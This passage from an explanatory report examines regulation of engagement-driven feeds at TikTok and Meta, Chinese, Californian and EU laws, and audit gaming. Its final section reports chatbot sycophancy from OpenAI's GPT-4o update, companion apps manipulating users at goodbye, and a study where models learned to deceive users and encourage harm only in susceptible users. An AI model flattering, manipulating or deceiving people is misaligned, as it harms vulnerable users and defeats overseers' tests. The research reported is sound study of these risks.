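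According to Martin, the investigators found that dispersion didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. The Commission's explanation, which Bot Mutiny quotes, is that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over people's choice to see less of something. It wants TikTok to make four changes:

1. Rely more on the preferences that users state explicitly.
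2. Stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations.
3. Make user controls easier to find and use.
4. Test the algorithm regularly.

An invented scoring rule shows why the Commission asks for both of the changes to ranking. Suppose a girl usually watches dieting videos for 40 seconds and comedy videos for 15, but has told TikTok that she wants less dieting (−1) and more comedy (+1). The feed scores each video as

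score = 0.1 × predicted seconds + w × stated preference

where w is the weight that TikTok gives to what she has told it.

| | Dieting video | Comedy video |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time counts, w = 1 | 4 − 1 = **3** | 1.5 + 1 = **2.5** |
| Viewing time counts, w = 2 | 4 − 2 = **2** | 1.5 + 2 = **3.5** |
| Viewing time doesn't count, w = 1 | **−1** | **1** |
| Viewing time counts, user has stated no preference | **4** | **1.5** |

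Under the original rule, the girl keeps getting dieting videos although she has asked for fewer. Either doubling w or ignoring viewing time would fix this. But no value of w would help a friend who watches the same videos and has never touched the controls. Dropping viewing time is the more important demand because it would also protect the many people who never tell TikTok what they want.

It is also the harder demand to meet. Without viewing time, both videos score zero for the friend, so TikTok would have to rank them by something else. If it relied on likes and comments, it could repeat some of Facebook's mistakes of 2018, and a girl who likes dieting videos would still get more of them. If it relied on surveys, it would have to predict nearly all the answers from behaviour, as Google and Kuaishou do, and viewing time is a main input to those predictions. It is unclear from the Commission's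 published demands whether TikTok could still use viewing time indirectly like this.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they "distort our platform's architecture". It said it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Figures on how many dieting videos people get in the weeks after pressing "not interested" would help settle that disagreement.

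The Commission has an easier task than the plaintiff in Los Angeles, who had to persuade a jury that the apps had harmed her. It only needs to show that TikTok's assessment and safeguards fell short of the law. But none of the three sets of findings is a final decision. TikTok can contest each of them, and the Commission could still change its conclusions.

### Companies that grade themselves

The law firm Slaughter and May told its clients that Articles 34 and 35 "rely on self-incrimination", because a company has to explain why its platform is dangerous before the Commission decides whether it has done enough. Martin reports that TikTok had itself identified some of the issues that the Commission now holds against it. Meta had also listed scam adverts as a risk in its assessments before the Commission's findings of December 2026.

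A company breaks Article 34 if it leaves out an obvious risk, but describing the risk precisely gives the regulator evidence for a fine. The safest course is therefore to mention every risk in general terms, list many safeguards and give few checkable numbers. TikTok's single Medium rating for a whole category fits this pattern. So does Meta's assessment, which sorts its risks into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams. Chapman and Steinberg object that this arrangement doesn't clearly connect product design to the harm the products might cause.

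The self-assessments still have some value. They record that the company knew about a risk, so it can't later claim ignorance, and they give investigators a list of safeguards to test. TikTok's account of its dispersion models, for example, gave the Commission claims to disprove. But someone has to check the claims, and *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first yearly overview of these risks by the European Board for Digital Services, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments more critically and use more outside research.

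The auditor should be the first to check, but the company pays the auditor's fee. The DSA has rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. For example, the fee can't depend on the result, and nobody can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Auditors still have an interest in being hired again, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Meta also pays its auditor under its American settlement, but the states have a say in who gets the job, so the auditor has a reason to satisfy both sides.

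The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen the risk assessment process. If every platform had to report how often teenagers see runs of similar videos, auditors would have an easier job, and regulators could compare TikTok with Instagram and this year with last year. But once passing depends on a number, a company has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way available.

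### How a platform could game the score

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies one way a platform could pass an audit without reducing harm. Suppose an auditor runs software that gives every recommended video a harm score from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average is low enough. A new caption or thumbnail may give a harmful video a much lower score without changing its effect on viewers, and the platform chooses which version to show.

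Here are three items from their worked example, with 0.10 as the highest average that passes:

| If the platform shows only | Ordinary score | Score after the repair | Harmful share of the feed | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful video in its original form | 0.85 | 0.85 | 100% | 0.72 |
| The same video with a changed presentation | 0.10 | 0.85 | 100% | 0.76 |
| A harmless video | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.62 |

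A feed made up entirely of the disguised harmful video is as safe as a feed of harmless videos by the ordinary score, and it earns the platform more. A regulator who saw the average fall from 0.85 to 0.10 would conclude that the platform had nearly solved the problem, even though viewers were seeing the same harmful material.

Burnat and Davidson propose a fix that groups the versions of each video and gives every version the highest score in its group. The platform then gains nothing by changing the caption, because the disguised video still scores 0.85. They prove that this is the smallest fix that removes the advantage of switching versions without lowering any version's original score.

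The repaired score also puts a limit on how much harm a platform can hide. If every harmful video counts for at least 0.85, a feed in which a share H of the videos is harmful must have an average score of at least 0.85 × H. Rearranging gives

H ≤ average score / 0.85

So a platform with an average score of 0.20 can show at most 23.5 percent harmful videos, whatever it does with the captions. In the researchers' simulation, a platform that maximised its own gain under that limit showed 7.4 percent. With the ordinary score, a harmful video can count for as little as 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 200 percent and therefore sets no limit.

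The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the auditor's groups and software. If the auditor wrongly groups a harmful video with harmless ones, the platform could fill the feed with it. If the software misses every version of some kind of harm, the repair has no high score to copy. Burnat and Davidson add a term for labelling mistakes to their formula, and warn that an average error rate isn't enough, because a platform can concentrate on the few videos the auditor got wrong. They tested the method on invented catalogues, not on a real service.

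Auditing rabbit holes would need a further step, because the harm comes from the sequence of videos. Each dieting video might deserve a harm score near zero, so an auditor would also have to count how many videos on one theme a person received. A platform could lower that count by labelling some dieting videos as recipes and others as fitness. To guard against this, the auditor could group videos by what they show, whatever their labels.

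The Commission kept its testing methods secret so that TikTok couldn't game the tests. This is sensible during an investigation, but it would work less well as a permanent arrangement. Companies would have to meet a standard they hadn't seen, and outside researchers couldn't check whether the tests were any good.

### Testing before launch

European regulators have mostly examined TikTok's feed while people were already using it. The DSA requires platforms to assess critical new features before launch, but this duty is unlikely to cover most changes to ranking, which are too small to seem critical. A proposal from Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, could cover these changes. According to Burnat and Davidson, Ofcom recommended in a 2025 consultation that services collect safety metrics while they test proposed or existing recommender systems on their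 platforms.

Large companies already run these tests, so the extra cost would be modest. Suppose a new version of a feed raises time spent by 0.5 percent and also raises the share of teenagers who see more than ten dieting videos in an hour from 4 to 5 percent. A team that records only time spent would launch it without noticing the second effect. Under Ofcom's proposal, the team would see that increase before deciding whether to launch, and a regulator could later ask why it went ahead.

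Collecting the numbers wouldn't by itself stop a harmful launch, because the company would still decide whether to launch. A short test would also miss slow effects, and small increases in teenagers' exposure to such videos could build up over many launches, just as small increases in time spent do. Detecting this would require a control group that keeps the old feed for a year, which might leave some of the teenagers in it worse off.

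## Laws on feed design in China, California and the European Union

Risk-assessment rules let a company design its feed however it likes if it can show that it has looked for harm and reduced it. Lawmakers in three places have instead tried to regulate the feed directly. In 2022, China banned recommendation models that induce addiction. California restricts personalised feeds for minors. The European Union's Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would require companies to let adults switch off features such as autoplay.

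### China's ban on addictive models

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued provisions on recommendation algorithms together with three other agencies. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022 and protect users of all ages. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and Article 17 requires a convenient way to switch off personalised recommendations. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags a service has attached to them. Article 7 requires companies to set up their own systems for reviewing the ethics of their algorithms, a duty that neither American nor European law imposes on ordinary feeds.

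The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the regulator can also order a service to stop publishing new content, which would severely damage a video app's business.

In China, companies must file their algorithms with the regulator if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In August 2022 the regulator published its first list, of 30 algorithms, from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, studied the registry that year and found that the public entries gave only short, general descriptions, while the regulator received more detail, including the companies' assessments of their own security risks. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company has filed an algorithm, but the public entries don't give them enough detail to judge whether it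 is addictive.

Compliance with the off-switch requirement is easier to see. Large apps, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, added a switch around the time the provisions took effect, but the registry doesn't show how many people use these switches. There is little sign that the ban on addictive models reduced viewing. Kuaishou's users spent roughly two hours a day on its app before the provisions and slightly more three years later. The platform whose bedtime reminders increased late-night viewing ran them in the same spring the ban began. This doesn't prove that the ban failed, because viewing might have risen faster without it, and long viewing isn't always compulsive. But Article 8 gives no measure of addiction, so a company can't easily tell when it has broken the rule.

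The regulator evidently thought that problems remained. In November 2024 it began a three-month campaign against several abuses of algorithms, including feeds that keep people hooked by showing them very similar content. The European Commission made a similar complaint about TikTok two years later.

Protecting users was only one of the state's aims. The provisions also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to display approved material prominently on home pages and lists of trending topics. Sheehan traces the provisions to a backlash in 2017 against Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that chose people's news by algorithm instead of through editors, which took that choice away from the Communist Party. This also explains why the duty to file depends on a service's influence over public opinion and not on how hard it is to stop using. China's regulator can see more of the ranking systems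 than most outside reviewers can, but it can use what it learns to control what people read as well as to protect them.

### California's limits on feeds for minors

California's 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) covers only minors. It defines an "addictive feed" as, roughly, a stream of posts chosen using information about the user, such as past behaviour. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the rules now in dispute. Platforms need verifiable parental consent to give minors such a feed. The default settings must turn personalisation off and limit a minor's feed to one hour a day. Minors can still search for videos and follow accounts. By 2027 platforms must also assess which users are minors, which raises the same privacy problem as the age checks in Meta's settlement.

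California's attorney general enforces the law. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged it in 2024. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the restriction on addictive feeds, according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the state in court. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases.

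### Is ranking a form of speech?

The companies argue that ranking is protected expression, so the government normally can't dictate it, just as it can't dictate an editor's choice of front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to platforms that remove or demote posts under their own content rules. But the court explicitly left open whether it also covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

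On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila held that the companies' personalised feeds fell on the unprotected side of that line. He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but that when it shows somebody cat videos, it is only predicting that they will watch, not telling them that cats are good. Davila called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Swift (2026), in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*, quotes him as saying that the companies "are not making any decisions" about what is interesting. Davila refused to block the law, which let the attorney general enforce all three disputed provisions (PPC Land, *Meta and TikTok lose*).

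The distinction is sensible, but real feeds don't fit it neatly. In a formula like X's, the predictions arguably reflect users' behaviour, but the company chooses the weights. Facebook presented its 2018 ranking change as a value judgement, and YouTube demotes videos that human evaluators consider misleading. Davila's description best fits a feed that maximises only viewing time, which few large platforms now claim to run.

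Under his reasoning, a company that ranks purely by engagement gets the least protection, while one that adds some values of its own has a better claim to be an editor. That might encourage companies to adopt better ranking criteria, or it might equally encourage them to add a few token values to strengthen their position in the next lawsuit.

The law professor Clay Calvert considers the ruling a blow to free speech. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026), he objects that it also harms minors by making it harder for them to find lawful content efficiently. This harm is real, particularly for a teenager with an unusual interest and few people to follow, but it is smaller than the harm of banning the content, because she can still search for it.

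Other courts have taken different views. The appeals court in *Anderson v. TikTok* treated recommendations as the company's own speech. That view would help companies challenge laws like California's, but it could also make them liable for what they recommend. The day after Davila's ruling, the New Mexico judge left Meta's ranking alone, partly because of the First Amendment.

Davila's decision was also preliminary. He found that the companies were unlikely to win, and they have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Later in August he declined to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

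It is too early to know how SB 976 affects teenagers' viewing or wellbeing. The closest evidence comes from the 2020 election study of chronological feeds, which looked at adults. It suggests that turning off personalisation may reduce use without improving what people see.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit

The DFA would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. It covers any business that sells to European consumers, not only large platforms. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission chose a regulation over another directive because a directive takes effect through 27 sets of national laws, and the Commission can enforce a rule itself only if the rule applies directly. National authorities would handle most cases, but the Commission could take on widespread ones and impose fines of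 up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

Article 10 prohibits online interfaces designed or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The DSA has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would close that gap. Its ban applies to any interface likely to manipulate people, so on its face a regulator wouldn't need to show that anyone intended to. A false "almost sold out" notice would be unlawful whether a designer wrote it or automated testing produced it.

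An annex lists ten practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, and the Commission could add more without a new law. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives examples including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked boxes for extras, and nagging pop-ups. These bans should be the easiest part to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a box was pre-ticked without first defining manipulation.

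The proposal would also treat the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, like a purchase. This matters for feeds because most people who scroll for longer than they intended haven't bought anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, regard the provision as a clarification of how courts and regulators already interpret the current law.

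### The off switch

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the DFA and a separate proposal on children, the EU KIDS Act, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would ban such features for children. The features would be on by default for adults, who would have the right to turn them off.

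The European Commission considered switching addictive design features off by default for everyone. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports that it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately test and profit from. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations aren't typical consumers, so it is weak evidence of what most Europeans want.

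Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the off switch on the grounds that many adults like these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also reports her promise that the switch would have to be "very visible". Her argument is a good one against a ban, but it doesn't show which default is better, because people who enjoy streaks could switch them on if they were off by default. If the Commission had expected most people to do so, it would have had less reason to worry about business models.

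Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that the switch will become another "stupid cookie banner", which people click away without reading. Article 29 might help, because it forbids businesses from undermining the new rules, including through interface design. A company that hid its off switch behind several menus would risk a fine, but the article wouldn't stop people from ignoring a clear switch.

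Domínguez de Olazábal also points out that some features covered by Article 17 may be manipulative enough to break Article 10, and that the proposal doesn't make clear whether providing an off switch would be a defence. If so, Article 17 could protect the features it was meant to restrain.

### Adverts that exploit people

Article 12 would ban two kinds of advertising based on profiling. Businesses could not target people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or use sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, to target anyone. These rules would change nothing for Facebook or TikTok, because the DSA already imposes them on online platforms and Article 12 exempts the platforms the DSA covers. The ban would mainly affect other apps, websites and shops.

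In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. A bank could still use signs of financial desperation to choose who sees its high-interest loans, as long as it avoided sensitive data. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers. He would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising. A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model".

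The bank's adverts might still be illegal. The proposal keeps the general ban on unfair practices, and its definition of vulnerable consumers includes people whose judgement is impaired by a grave misfortune. But a regulator would have to prove unfairness case by case, a slow process that specific bans are meant to avoid.

### Industry's objections

Apple, Google and TikTok argued before the proposal that existing law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Three retail associations make a similar case in a statement included in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They want better enforcement against foreign sellers who ignore the current rules, and fear that new rules will mostly burden businesses that obey the law.

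The European Commission used an existing law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), to object to TikTok's autoplay and ranking. But its findings aren't final, and they came more than two years after the DSA's duties began to apply to TikTok. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project, found that three rounds of risk assessments had largely avoided addressing the risks of engagement-based design. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks also doesn't apply to a language app or a small game with addictive streaks.

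The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, raises a better objection about privacy. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) warns that companies would have to monitor people's behaviour to work out who is in financial distress or struggling with an addiction. The articles on advertising and pricing partly address this by stating that businesses needn't process extra data to identify vulnerable people. But a company can then avoid the bans by not knowing which of its users are vulnerable. For example, a platform whose model finds desperate borrowers without labelling them might truthfully say it doesn't know who they are.

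The association also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could apply to reminders to turn on two-step login. That looks like a drafting problem that lawmakers could fix with an exception.

### Defaults, switches and bans

People tend to keep default settings. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and co-authors pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people who end up with an option from 50 to about 75 percent. The effects varied widely, and few of the studies were about social media. Use of optional settings on the platforms also varies. Meta expected 1 percent of teenagers to use its break reminders, while a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants already used X's chronological feed, which is in a tab at the top of the screen.

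To see how this affects a company's incentives, suppose an app has 100 million users and earns half a cent per minute of viewing. Its engineers can improve autoplay so that everyone who has it on watches three more minutes a day, which would earn the company another 1.5 cents a day from each of those users.

| Rule | Users with autoplay on | Daily gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 million | $1.5 million |
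| Off switch that 1 percent use | 99 million | $1.485 million |
| Prominent off switch that 25 percent use | 75 million | $1.125 million |
| Off by default, and 25 percent turn it on | 25 million | $375,000 |
| Ban | 0 | $0 |

Even a popular off switch for autoplay leaves the company with three quarters of its incentive to make autoplay harder to resist. The switch does little for people who never find it, but it may still be worth having because it can help people who know they watch too much, and those who use it may be the heaviest viewers.

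Turning autoplay off by default removes most of that incentive but gives the company a reason to persuade people to turn it on. If autoplay as a whole adds ten minutes of viewing a day, each person who turns it on is worth 5 cents a day, and persuading another 10 million people would bring in $500,000 a day. The company would earn less by improving the feature, so it would probably focus on prompting people to turn it on. A protective default therefore also needs something like Article 10's ban on nagging. SB 976 instead addresses the problem by requiring a parent's consent.

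A company can also set no default and ask everyone to choose. In 2021, Apple replaced a little-used iPhone setting that limited tracking with a question that every app had to ask before tracking someone. Most people refused, and Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. People had been able to limit tracking for years, but the choice became expensive for Meta only when apps had to ask them directly. The result can also depend on who designs the question. Apple had no stake in people agreeing to be tracked, whereas websites design many of the cookie banners Van Sparrentak mentioned and make "accept" the easiest answer.

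Banning a feature removes the incentive to improve it, but also takes it away from people who enjoyed it. It also gives engineers a reason to make up the lost usage in other ways, perhaps with better notifications or shorter videos. China's rule avoids this by banning addiction itself instead of particular features, but regulators must then decide how much use is too much. California's law takes away the data that makes a feed so effective, but a platform could still show teenagers whatever holds the average viewer longest. The Commission's demand that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos comes closer to regulating what the algorithm optimises for than any of these three laws.

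## Chatbots trained on user approval

A chatbot writes its own replies rather than choosing among other people's posts as a feed does, but its developer still has to decide which replies count as good. One easy measure is whether users like them. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy.

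### How approval gets into a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines several scores, including scores for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

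Users' approval can also decide which version of a chatbot the public gets, because companies compare finished versions in A/B tests. Approval affects revenue too, because people who like a chatbot are more likely to keep paying for it or, if it carries adverts, to see more of them.

Meta openly tunes some of its chatbots for engagement, much as it would tune a feed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta optimised these models "directly for product engagement metrics". Between the launch in July 2024 and April 2025, the company tested eight new versions for a week each, and seven increased engagement. In the best result, usage rose 19.4 percent among people who used the characters.

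Meta's staff considered training directly on thumbs-up reactions but decided they were too easy to game. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and saying good night, so a model rewarded for these reactions would learn to flatter. Meta used predictions of these reactions only to help select training examples. Its main reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. This avoids one cause of flattery, but the goal is still engagement, and the main measures that Nie and colleagues list don't include loneliness or dependence on the chatbot.

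### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

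Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has half the weight of the main reward, the candid reply scores higher overall, 1.05 to 0.95. If the two have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. A modest change in the weights reverses the order, as it can in a feed.

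Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines told the model to avoid it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

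The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which are much the same as what the new training signal rewarded. A model that has learned to win users' approval will usually do well on such a test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

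The company then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds a promise to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, which is roughly what YouTube set out to do with its surveys. Unlike the review process Facebook set up in 2014, these promises cover product launches and not just research. But nobody outside OpenAI can stop a launch that the company's own tests have flagged.

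### Companion apps that don't want you to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had tried one and 52 percent used them regularly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

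The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two people judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They collected 200 replies from each app:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4 percent. Flourish is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, hinting at something interesting to come, and writing as if the chatbot had physically grabbed the user.

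To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they expected to enjoy it. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving.

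This fits Noggle's idea of pressure well, since many people kept talking while trying to leave. The gain is small, though, at about a minute per goodbye, and only 12 to 23 percent of the chatbot conversations the researchers examined beforehand contained a goodbye. The share was above half in the longest conversations, so heavy users may encounter these tactics most often. The participants in the experiment were new to the chatbot, and the experiment can't show whether the tactics bring people back the next day.

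In a further experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting these replies. Needy and coercive ones made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the hint about one more thing did not. Market pressure may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

De Freitas and colleagues did not show that anyone at these companies wrote the tactics deliberately. Users created popular characters on some of the apps, and a possessive reply may simply be in character. A/B tests could also have favoured such replies. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences between the apps, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

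### Learning to target the susceptible

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model might learn from thumbs-up ratings if some users can be talked into giving them for bad reasons. The experiments started with a small, safety-trained model and used other language models to play the users.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users approved of encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, since the user couldn't see the error.

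The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A hypothetical example with 1,000 users shows why so small a group can be enough to produce this behaviour. Ordinary users approve of 80 percent of honest replies and 10 percent of harmful ones, while susceptible users approve of 20 percent of honest replies and 90 percent of harmful ones.

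| Model's behaviour | Approvals from 980 ordinary users | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Harmful with everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful only with susceptible users | 784 | 18 | **802** |

An A/B test would record the last version as a 1.8 percent improvement. Meta's advertising system can similarly single out likely scam victims, but a fraudster has to supply the advert. A chatbot can write the harmful message itself, for one person, and no outsider may ever see it.

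The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful examples helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

Chatbot developers publish more about their tests than social media companies do. OpenAI, for instance, publishes descriptions of its safety testing for major launches. But the models that targeted 2 percent of users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so even accurate published scores could fail to reveal such targeting.

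Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in this study to be exploitable, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens. But real chatbots do have cues about their users, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its sycophancy worse.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

Later research has confirmed that deployed chatbots flatter people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. People trusted the sycophantic models more, which gives developers little commercial reason to make them less sycophantic. Sycophancy can be seriously harmful to someone losing touch with reality. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language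 models that serve people's wellbeing, describes a chatbot that kept affirming users' interpretations of what they were experiencing even as they told it they were frightened or unsure.

Researchers have usually blamed chatbots' sycophancy on training on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or validated the user's conduct. Models that had learned from example answers but had not yet been trained on preferences already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

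So the thumbs-up reward may have amplified a habit that GPT-4o already had. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the main reward had been holding sycophancy back. Yang and colleagues can't rule out a larger effect from live ratings by ChatGPT's users, because the three models learned from fixed sets of preferences. Example answers could also carry over flattery from older chatbots if developers used those chatbots to write the answers. Either way, developers choose the examples, which makes it harder for them to say that they are only giving users what users want.

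### Subscriptions and adverts

Charging users directly changes a chatbot company's incentives because every reply costs money to produce. Suppose a reply costs one cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and gets 500 replies leaves the company $15, while one who gets 600 leaves it $14, so the company wants subscribers to renew but gains nothing from longer conversations. If each reply to a free user brings in two cents from adverts, 500 replies leave the company $5 and 600 leave it $6. Flattery can be profitable in both cases, but each extra message adds to profit only when adverts fund the replies.

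OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, beginning with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It said it would label adverts and keep them separate from answers, that they would not influence what ChatGPT wrote, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also ruled out adverts for users it believed to be under 18, or next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics. These limits address the fear that a chatbot will recommend whatever a sponsor pays for, but they do less about the incentive to prolong conversations. OpenAI said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't check this without seeing its reward signals and launch metrics.

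### Rules and lawsuits

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that the chatbot is not human where people might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early draft would have banned unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that ban, so the law doesn't specifically forbid the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act might forbid them, if courts treat a chatbot's replies as part of an interface likely to manipulate consumers.

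American states have mostly relied on older consumer protection laws. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned a dozen companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2025). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of deceptive marketing and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew people "further and further into engagement" by simulating a personal connection.

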